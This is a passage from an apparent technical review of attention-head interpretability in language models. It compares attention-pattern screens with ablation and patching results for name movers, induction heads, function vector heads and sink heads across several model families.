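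In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these results, although GPT-2 small gave the most true answers when they multiplied the attention by ten instead of five. When they used prompts in which the first statement was true, strengthening the same heads suppressed the *true* answer, so the heads seem to oppose copying in general and have no special connection to facts. The size of this effect depended on the subject of the prompt. An analyst who had tested only false statements could have labelled them "truth heads" based on both attention and ablation.

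### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues expected that removing all three name movers would ruin the model's performance. Instead, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first mention of the wrong name, and one attends to the subject of the second clause. After the loss, one of the two negative name movers lowered the right name less than before, and the other, 10.7, began to raise it.

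An ordinary ablation measures the lost contribution and this compensation together. If the removed heads had contributed *d* to the logit difference, and each later head *c* contributed $x_c$ before the ablation and $y_c$ after it, then roughly

$$\text{change in logit difference}\approx -d+\sum_c (y_c-x_c)$$

If the second term nearly cancels the first, a large contribution looks close to zero. McDougall and colleagues used the differences $y_c-x_c$ to divide the compensation among the later heads, and attributed 39% of it to the two negative name movers. These heads had less to suppress because no name movers were predicting "Mary".

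The backup heads, in contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are ablated. Their attention in the intact model can therefore understate what they are able to do. Because they compensate for the ablated name movers, a small ablation effect can also understate how much the name movers contributed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because dropout randomly switched off parts of it during training. But McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in models trained without dropout too, so dropout can't be the only cause of that part of the compensation.

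Compensation can even give an ablation's measured effect the wrong sign. In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages. The logit difference fell from 2.62 to 2.26 when they removed head 9.9, and to 1.91 when they also removed 10.0. Removing 9.6, the last of the three name movers, then raised it to 2.11. Someone who saw only that last step would conclude that 9.6 had been lowering the logit difference.

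The two negative heads also compensate for each other. In the same tests, removing 11.10 alone increased the logit difference by 0.51 and removing 10.7 alone increased it by 0.65, but removing both increased it by 1.45. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 is absent.

Path patching avoids this problem for direct effects by preventing the other heads from responding. Removing whole groups of heads can also reveal a hidden contribution, but only if the researcher picks the right group. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87% of its original value. GPT-2 small must have other ways to complete the sentence that the circuit's 26 heads don't capture.

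### Four attention screens in three larger models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether attention to the right name also identifies important heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it activates only some of its roughly seven billion parameters at a time.

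Xu ran 500 versions of the Mary-and-John prompt and selected heads with four screens based only on attention. Two screens looked for previous-token heads and induction heads by their attention patterns. The third looked for name movers, ranking heads by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{mean attention to the right name}}{\text{mean attention to the wrong name, at whichever mention gets more}}$$

The fourth screen selected candidate S-inhibition heads, which had to give a mention of the wrong name an attention weight of at least 0.1 and at least twice the attention they gave the right name. For the last two screens, Xu mean-ablated the top five heads and used ten matched random draws as a control. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the random draws in brackets.

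| Model and accuracy | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name-mover candidates | S-inhibition candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) |
| OLMo 1B, 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Pythia had the clearest name-mover candidate of any model, head 13.1, which attended to the right name about 20 times as much as to the other. Removing it and the four next-best candidates improved performance by 7 points. That is about one standard deviation above the average for removing random heads, so it is weak evidence that these heads hurt the prediction. In OLMoE, the highest ratio was 7.7, but removing the top five heads did far more damage than removing random ones. The attention ratio was therefore a poor guide to which model depended on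 these heads.

However, a head can have a high ratio without giving much attention to either name. A head that gives .02 to the right name and .001 to the other also has a ratio of 20. The result is therefore weaker evidence about heads with high mean attention than it seems, although Xu describes the attention to the right name in these layers as strong.

Pythia depended far more on its previous-token heads, and removing them lowered its score by 82 points. This did not change its accuracy on a task about dates, so the drop did not come from general damage to the model. But a ranking by attention from the final position to "Mary" would miss these heads, because from there they attend to the word just before.

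Removing Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6% and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. If the separate effects of +7 and −33 points simply added up, accuracy would have fallen by about 26 points, but it fell by 53. The name-mover candidates may therefore matter when the other group is missing, much like backup heads. The random controls removed only five heads at a time, so they don't show how much damage removing ten random heads would do.

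OLMoE preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy was only 58.6% because it often ranked some other word, such as "the", above both names. The 18-point drop in accuracy may be a success for attention as a criterion, but it could also mean that OLMoE chose such words more often, without becoming any worse at telling the names apart. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates, by contrast, left accuracy about the same but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

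Xu summarizes many comparisons as ratios, such as "34×" for the name-mover candidates in OLMoE. The denominator of that ratio is a random average of about half a point, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so slightly different draws could have changed the ratio greatly. A safer summary is that the effect was more than three standard deviations from the random average in OLMoE and less than one in OLMo. With only ten random draws, even a set of heads that does more damage than all ten random sets has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

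### When attention to the answer finds harmful heads

Xu repeated the procedure on three other tasks, with an attention screen designed for each. It worked best in Pythia on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model must supply a later year. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to "32" lowered accuracy by 69 points, while none of the ten random draws had a noticeable effect. In OLMo, removing the equivalent heads lowered accuracy by less than one point but reduced the logit difference by 1.98.

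On sequences such as days of the week, the screen selected heads that attend to the latest item. Removing the top five lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but this isn't decisive because removing random heads lowered it by 57.5 ± 18.1. All five were in the first layer, where removing almost any heads does serious damage. In OLMoE, removing the screened heads lowered the score by only 2 points, while removing previous-token heads lowered it by 58.

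The most striking failure came from prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. In Pythia, the five top-ranked heads gave the right city between .30 and .40 of their attention. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Their attention to the wrong city was nearly as high, between .20 and .34, which may partly explain why they lowered accuracy.

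Xu attributes the harm to another function of these heads. On other text, four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu argues that their resulting output competes with the right answer. When Xu excluded such heads, the next five did support the task, and removing them lowered performance by 16.2 points. But the same exclusion failed in OLMo, where it discarded the heads that the task depended on. Xu also did not measure what Pythia's five heads write, so they might instead be suppressing the names of the cities, as negative name movers do.

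A head's role can also change from task to task within one model. Heads 8.7 and 12.1 in Pythia are among the five S-inhibition candidates whose removal lowered performance on the name task by 33 points. They are also among the five heads whose individual removal improved answers about where people live.

Xu sorts the results into five categories:

| Category | What happens when the screened heads are removed | Example |
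|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect of any screen for that model and task, at least three times the random effect | OLMoE's name movers |
| Secondary cause | A clear effect, usually 10 points or more and at least three times the random effect, but another screen has a larger one | Pythia's S-inhibition heads |
| Correlate | Little or no harm, though the heads attend as expected | Pythia's name movers |
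| Interferer | Performance improves, including when the heads are removed one at a time | Pythia's heads for where people live |
| Null | An effect within about one standard deviation of the random average, or at most twice its size | OLMoE's heads for the next item in a sequence |

The categories are useful because "important" and "unimportant" don't cover all these outcomes, but their boundaries are loose. Xu counts OLMo's name movers as a secondary cause, although their effect was only 1.8 times the random one, which is null under the thresholds. The "correlate" label for Pythia's name movers is also hard to reconcile with the large loss when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads. Xu recommends ablating heads individually to distinguish harmful ones from helpful ones. This helps, but it wouldn't reliably reveal heads that compensate for each other.

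These results come from one author's preprint and from a single trained copy of each model. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts and ranked it first among all words on 13%, and concludes that it can't do the task. Both figures are far below the 99.3% preference that Wang and colleagues had measured and the roughly 80% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, so they very likely understate what GPT-2 small can do. One possible reason is that Xu chose words that are single tokens in the three larger models but didn't require this for GPT-2. The larger models preferred the right name on at least 99.6% of prompts, so their results don't depend on the GPT-2 figures, but the conflict is a reason for an independent replication.

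### Different circuits for different templates

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They found that it is an oversimplification to treat "the circuit" as one set of heads for all versions of the sentence, as this report has so far.

Their method starts with a head that directly affects the answer and looks for what causes it to attend to a particular token. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, along the directions that the head's query-key matrix responds to. It then removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The method treats the removed contributions as the causes of that attention and repeats the process on any heads that produced them.

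Franco and colleagues applied this to prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the other. The wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead formed many smaller groups based on the wording. When they gave a multilingual model translated prompts, its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

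The name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small takes part in both groups but receives very different input in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. It relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure when the right name comes first. These descriptions are tentative, because a language model wrote them from examples, and only 63% of the model's signals passed the researchers' test for a meaningful description. The method also doesn't trace what caused the feedforward parts' output.

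Averaging over templates can hide such differences. Suppose one head has a selection rate of 90% when the right name comes first and 10% when it comes second, while another has 50% in both cases. On an evenly mixed set of prompts, both have a rate of 50%. Reporting the rates separately for each template would reveal the difference between these two heads, but it wouldn't help with a head like 9.9, which can attend to the right name under both orders for different reasons. A researcher has to examine the earlier heads that direct its attention to see those reasons.

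Xu's 500 name prompts included both orders of the names but only one wording. If Pythia 1B is as sensitive to wording as the smaller related model, the previous-token heads that mattered so much on those prompts might matter less in a sentence that begins with "While" or "Then".

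## Induction heads and function vector heads: attention pattern against measured effect

Name movers and S-inhibition heads are specific to one kind of sentence. Researchers have claimed a broader role for induction heads, four of which help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name. They argue that induction heads are largely responsible for *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. Later ablations have both supported and undermined this claim.

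Suppose a text mentions "Rosalind Okafor" and later reaches "Rosalind" again. At the second "Rosalind", an induction head attends to "Okafor" and raises that token's logit. In general, after A B ... A, it attends to B. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about "Rosalind" to the position of "Okafor". The key at "Okafor" then reflects the word before it, so it matches the induction head's query at the second "Rosalind".

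Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. They proposed that these heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. Ablations strongly supported this for small attention-only models, but they acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

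Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The term more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model must handle a new case. They noted the difference and chose their measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks are chosen.

### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

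To find induction heads, researchers usually give the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat the sequence, and measure how much attention goes to the token that should come next. If $r_i$ is the *i*-th token and $r'_i$ is its repeat, a head's prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A(r'_i,\,r_{i+1})$$

where *n* is the length of the sequence and $r_{n+1}$ is the first token of the repeat. This is a mean attention magnitude whose target moves along with the text. Random tokens ensure that a head can't score well by attending to familiar word pairs.

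Olsson and colleagues required an induction head to attend to B and to raise B's logit. The score measures only the attention, so a head that attends to B and lowers B's logit could score just as high. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) consider the score sufficient because heads that copy are common, while heads that attend in this way are rarer. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

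### Heads that carry the task

The prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" calls for the answer "late". That word isn't in the prompt, so a head can't supply it by copying. Some part of the model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that pass on this information. They averaged each head's output at the final token over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was, and inserted the average output into the model's run on the shuffled prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

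$$P(y\mid \tilde p,\ a:=\bar a^{\,t})-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on task $t$. Averaging this quantity over prompts and tasks gives each head's score, and the heads with the highest scores are now called function vector heads. The method is a form of denoising, so it tests sufficiency rather than necessity.

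The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its "function vector". Todd and colleagues built the vector from the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads and added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the 6-billion-parameter model. On six tasks, this raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. These figures count only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten unshuffled examples.

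At the final token, a colon, the ten heads attended mainly to the example answers, such as "cold" and "short". An induction head would attend to them too, because they followed earlier colons. But some of the ten didn't show the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens. Ranking heads by attention to the example answers could therefore select either kind, although induction heads copy a word and function vector heads convey a task.

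### Removing each kind without the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in twelve models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They computed both scores for every head and took the top 2% on each.

In seven models, no head was in both sets, and in the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the sets are small. The smallest model has 48 heads, so each set contains about one head and an overlap of zero means little. Even in a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 10% is only two heads. The two scores were related, since in most models the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

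Yin and Steinhardt measured the effects on few-shot learning by mean-ablating the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads on each score. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to compute the function vector scores. Removing function vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, particularly in larger models, and removing induction heads hurt it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads converged, perhaps because the two sets overlapped more.

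They therefore repeated the ablations, keeping the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still severely reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

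This is strong evidence that a high prefix-matching score doesn't identify the heads that few-shot learning depends on in the larger models. However, the comparison is uneven because the function vector score already measures how much a head can improve few-shot answers. Excluding the top-scoring heads removes heads already known to affect those answers, so the remaining heads could be expected to matter less. The finding that function vector heads still mattered after the top induction heads were excluded is more informative.

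The older claim was better supported on its original measure, the advantage at the 500th token. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from applying evidence about one kind of in-context learning to another.

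Induction heads may also help during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise around the same time. Function vector heads appeared only at about step 16,000. Many of them started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to remove induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

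Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead tried to strengthen induction during training. They trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, some of them on data that included sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. This raised induction scores but didn't reliably improve few-shot results. On tasks similar to those of Todd and colleagues, the best billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text.

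When Sabry and Belz ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, few-shot performance fell more than when they ablated matched random heads. Models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop. The models with stronger induction scores therefore did not depend more on their top induction heads, possibly because the extra training spread the same function over more heads.

### Blocking the pattern but keeping the head

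Crosbie and Shutova reached a more favourable conclusion about induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a control, random heads from the same layers.

They also tested the attention pattern directly. They left the heads in place but prevented each token from attending, in those heads, to tokens that had directly followed earlier members of its category. If the current word was a fruit, for instance, the heads couldn't attend to whatever had followed earlier fruits.

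In one of the abstract tasks, a four-letter sequence got the label "Foo" if it repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) were "Foo" and pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession) were "Bar". A harder version had four kinds of pairs and four labels. The table shows accuracy with 3% of heads treated. Prompts contained ten examples for tasks with two labels and 20 for the task with four.

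| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
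| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

In Llama, blocking the heads' attention pattern reproduced most of the loss from removing them, although only a little over half on word pairs with two labels. The model therefore depends on where these heads attend, and the score had identified the right heads for these tasks.

In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. This can happen because a head with blocked positions still has to distribute all of its attention. If it normally gives 90% to those positions, blocking them multiplies its other weights by ten, and it then writes information that the model doesn't usually get from it. Some of the damage may come from this redistributed attention. Blocking an equal share of attention to other tokens in the same heads would have helped to separate this effect from the loss of the pattern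 itself.

These results conflict less with Yin and Steinhardt's than they seem to. The right label is always in the prompt here, so a head can help by copying it, which wouldn't work for producing a new opposite or translation. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't exclude function vector heads from the heads they intervened on. Blocking the induction pattern at the final colon cuts off attention to the example labels, where function vector heads mainly attend. The experiment shows that the model needs this attention, but not whether the heads use it to copy a label or to convey the task.

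On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova removed heads but didn't block the attention pattern. They measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Removing whole heads again leaves open which of their functions mattered.

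### Heads that the score misses

A prefix-matching score measures only one step of the process. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested models on random text that contained A B and ended with a second A. In OLMoE, head 15 in layer 3 attends from the second A to the first A instead of to B, which makes it a duplicate-token head, like those that mark the repeated "John" in GPT-2 small. Its attention to B never exceeded the level an even spread would give, and the screen required 50 times that level.

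Ablating this head nevertheless reduced accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.48 points for random heads from the same layer. The intact model was right only about 4% to 5% of the time, so ablating the head removed most of the model's accuracy.

Xu explains this by treating the detection of an earlier occurrence as a step of induction. In the two-head mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe, however, the first head is a previous-token head. The duplicate-token head might instead pass the position of the first A to a later head, which could then attend to the position after it, but Xu didn't trace such a connection.

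The screen can also miss heads whose attention patterns change during training. One OLMoE head started out giving B 156 times the attention it would get from an even spread, but ended near the even-spread level because it had become a duplicate-token head. The finished model still lost 3.1 points when this head was removed. Heads that had become attention sinks no longer mattered. In all three models Xu studied, the first and final lists of induction heads had a Jaccard index of only about 0.3, so a ranking from one stage of training may be a poor guide to another stage.

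The score also misses heads that match tokens by meaning or sound. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an interactive tool to inspect heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found one that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". This fits the induction pattern if A is "a word with an *ee* sound", though it isn't literal induction because "gleam" hadn't occurred before. Other heads matched translations, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

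Luger and colleagues broke the rhyming head's computation into interpretable features and found that only the choice of where to attend was fuzzy. The head copied the content at that position, just as a literal induction head would. A prefix-matching score counts only identical tokens, so it can rank such a head low even if the head does the same job as an induction head. They didn't ablate the head, so it is unclear how much the model depends on it.

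Sometimes even the attended word doesn't show what a head is responding to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of "a", and the later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The words alone would not have suggested "a" as a target token.

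### Heads that attend to the odd item out

The reverse error is to select heads that attend to an important token but contribute little to the prediction. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) gives an example from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". People had done the same task with icons while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements.

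A head received a high brain score if the sequence patterns that produced similar brain activity also produced similar outputs from the head. This score had almost no relation to the heads' causal effects. Its rank correlation with a patching score averaged 0.017. An ablation test then zeroed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads. The excess loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for function vector heads, with 12.5% of all heads removed, and at 12.8 points for heads ranked by brain score, with 24.5% removed.

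Among the heads in Llama-3.1-70B with the highest brain scores, one group attended mainly to the item that occurs only once. In "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", "risk" is both the most distinctive word and the answer. Pinier and colleagues called these novelty heads and ranked all heads in every model by how closely their attention matched this pattern. The top 1% also tended to attend where people looked, with an average rank correlation of 0.37.

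Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5% when 800 novelty heads were removed, while removing as many random heads typically left it below 50%. Some novelty heads may still be useful despite this result. If a task depends on a small number of heads, random removal will hit some of them, and removing any set that omits them will do less damage by comparison. The profile is also common, with almost half of all heads meeting the study's threshold for it.

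Function vector heads tended to attend to the same item when it was the answer, so attention to that item didn't distinguish the heads that mattered most from those that mattered little. The random heads didn't come from matching layers, which may explain some of the differences between groups.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

These comparisons take ablation as the standard, but different types of ablation don't always give the same results. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using zeros and using the output of another randomly chosen head, and their conclusions held. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the results were less stable.

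The experiment measured a feature in layer 12 that responds when a recent token repeats. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The table shows how the feature's activity on prompts of the form A B ... A changed when the experimenter ablated heads in the same layer.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
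| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation makes head 3 look like the main source of the feature. Under mean ablation, head 3 appears to suppress the feature slightly, and head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation, has the largest effect.

Zeroing a head can disturb later parts of the model, but only the layer's feedforward part lies between the heads and the feature, so there is limited room for such a disturbance. Mean ablation may instead have hidden the effect. The average came from the same prompts, all of which contained a repetition, so it would preserve any signal that head 3 sends every time. Repeating the mean ablation with an average over texts without repetitions would test this.

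The prompts used to compute the mean matter as much as the choice between zero and mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary English sentences, so their ablation removed any output that a head produces only on few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their few-shot tasks, which preserves any output that a head produces on all of them. This could make induction heads look less important in their study, but it probably isn't the main reason for the different conclusions, since they got similar results with zero ablation.

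### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Even a reliable ablation doesn't show what a head does. Quirke (*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, 2026) tested a common way of assigning roles to heads, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He checked whether removing a head damages the answer, whether a simple classifier can read the type of question from the head's output, and whether restoring that output repairs the damage. As a fourth check, he moved the output to a prompt that requires a different computation.

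In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on time arithmetic, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. These results do not by themselves show that the head carries the information about whether to add or subtract.

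When Quirke then copied this head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But a control in which both prompts asked for the same computation produced a larger rise of 1.338, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. The head is in the model's first layer, where its input contains little more than the individual tokens, so it may just carry information about the question's wording.

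None of the heads he tested passed all four checks. He ran the full set of transfer controls on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, so other heads might pass. The fourth check is also hard to pass because the new prompt already specifies a different computation. The same kind of test did detect known function vectors when the prompt left the task open, much as in Todd and colleagues' experiments on prompts with shuffled answers or no examples. A head's output could therefore convey a task when the prompt doesn't specify one, but fail to override an explicit instruction.

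## Heads that attend to the same place on every prompt

Name movers and induction heads attend to different positions as the text changes. Many other heads give much of their attention to the same position, usually the first, whatever the text. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term *attention sink* for this in 2024, as Xu recounts.

The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero. For example, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word has no match when the word is new, but its weights must still go somewhere. Its output can still be close to zero if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token is suitable because every later position can attend to it. Retrieval heads seem to attend to the first token for this reason when a model fails to find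 the needle.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.95 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.095. If the remaining 0.05 goes to a word whose value vector has length 10, that word contributes a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long. If the remaining weight goes to other short vectors instead, the head writes almost nothing, even though its mean attention to the first token is still 0.95.

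A head's output can change a great deal even when its attention to the first token has low variance. If the weight on the first token alternates between 0.95 and 0.90, its variance is only about 0.0006. But the weight on the other word alternates between 0.05 and 0.10, so that word's contribution doubles from 0.5 to 1.

A sink can also be the token the researcher is studying. In prompts that begin "Mary and John went to the store", with no special marker before "Mary", any head that uses the first token as a sink would have high mean attention to "Mary", and that attention would vary little across prompts.

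### How common are sink heads?

Xu estimates that 54% of heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo are of this kind. Xu gives the range for models with about a billion active parameters as 43% to 78%, but the 43% comes from Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. In a companion paper, Xu gives somewhat higher figures for the three larger models (58%, 76% and 81%).

These shares don't estimate how many heads are inactive, because a head can be in the sink class while giving nearly nine tenths of its attention to other tokens. Xu put a head in that class if, on artificial texts of 256 tokens, it favored the first token most and gave it at least 30 times a baseline weight. Xu defines the baseline as an even spread, which would put the threshold at about 12% of the head's attention. But some of the published ratios are above 255, the most that this definition allows, so the baseline was probably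 the head's actual average weight on the other tokens. The threshold would then be about 11%. The artificial texts may also have inflated the shares, because they contained little that many heads respond to.

Some heads in this class do matter. When OLMo had to recall which city a person lives in, the five heads that Xu's attention screen ranked highest were all in the sink class. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 percentage points for three of the heads, raised it by 13 points for another, and barely changed it for the fifth. Removing the five highest-ranked heads outside the class lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

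Xu found no sink heads in the first two layers of any of the three models, at any training stage examined. They first appeared in middle or late layers, and heads that became sinks stayed sinks. An experiment that compares removing sink heads with removing random heads therefore has to exclude the first two layers when choosing the random heads.

### Which heads can a model do without?

To find out which heads are really inactive, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared scores based on attention weights, value vectors and head outputs. The paper is a revised version of the study of dormant heads mentioned earlier. It uses six basic scores:

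| What the score measures | Value that suggests inactivity |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of all the value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output over all tokens | Low |

Each score also has a version divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 scores in all. The division adjusts for differences in typical lengths between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 can be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

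The scores selected quite different heads. When each was set to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by any other kind of score were also flagged for attention to the first token. Chance would produce an overlap of about 10%.

The researchers then tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers scored every head and set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero. They tried several thresholds, which flagged up to about 30% of heads, and recorded the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

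Scoring heads by their attention to the first token allowed an average of 4.61% of heads to be zeroed. Using the best of the other 11 scores for each model raised the average to 12.18%. Average output length relative to the layer was the best score in eight of the 14 models. The difference was especially large in the final, instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2, where 19.54% of heads could be zeroed using this score and only 1.46% using attention to the first token.

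The comparison of averages favors the alternatives, because the 12.18% uses the best of 11 scores on the same questions, while attention to the first token is a single score. Four of the 14 models are also versions of a single OLMo-2 model. Without them, the average gap shrinks from 7.6 to 4.4 percentage points. Three models allow a fairer comparison, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report layer-adjusted output length for them whether or not it was the best score. That score found 8.60% of heads on average, against 2.64% for attention to the first token, so the advantage doesn't come only from choosing the best score afterwards.

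Attention to the first token still did best in three models, though by at most 1.2 points. On two other benchmarks, the best alternatives again identified about twice as many removable heads on average: 21.4% versus 10.0% on questions about everyday physics, and 14.5% versus 6.9% on working out what a pronoun refers to.

First-token attention did poorly partly because the sink isn't always the first token. OLMo-2 uses two sink tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. Another reason is the length of the MMLU prompts, which included five worked examples and were often about 3,000 tokens long. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 on these prompts, the researchers had to set the threshold at an average weight of 0.077. A head near that threshold is hardly a sink like the one in the 0.95 example. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that average attention to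 the first token falls as texts get longer, although it falls least in the strongest sink heads.

The researchers chose the heads anew for each question, so the 12% is not a share of heads that anyone could delete permanently. They cite an earlier experiment in which zeroing a head in Llama-2-7B had different effects on text from Wikipedia and from GitHub. Removing the heads also saves no computation, because the best score requires each head's output, which the model must compute first. Accuracy can also stay stable while the model becomes less confident in the right answers.

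### Are sink heads surplus or damaged?

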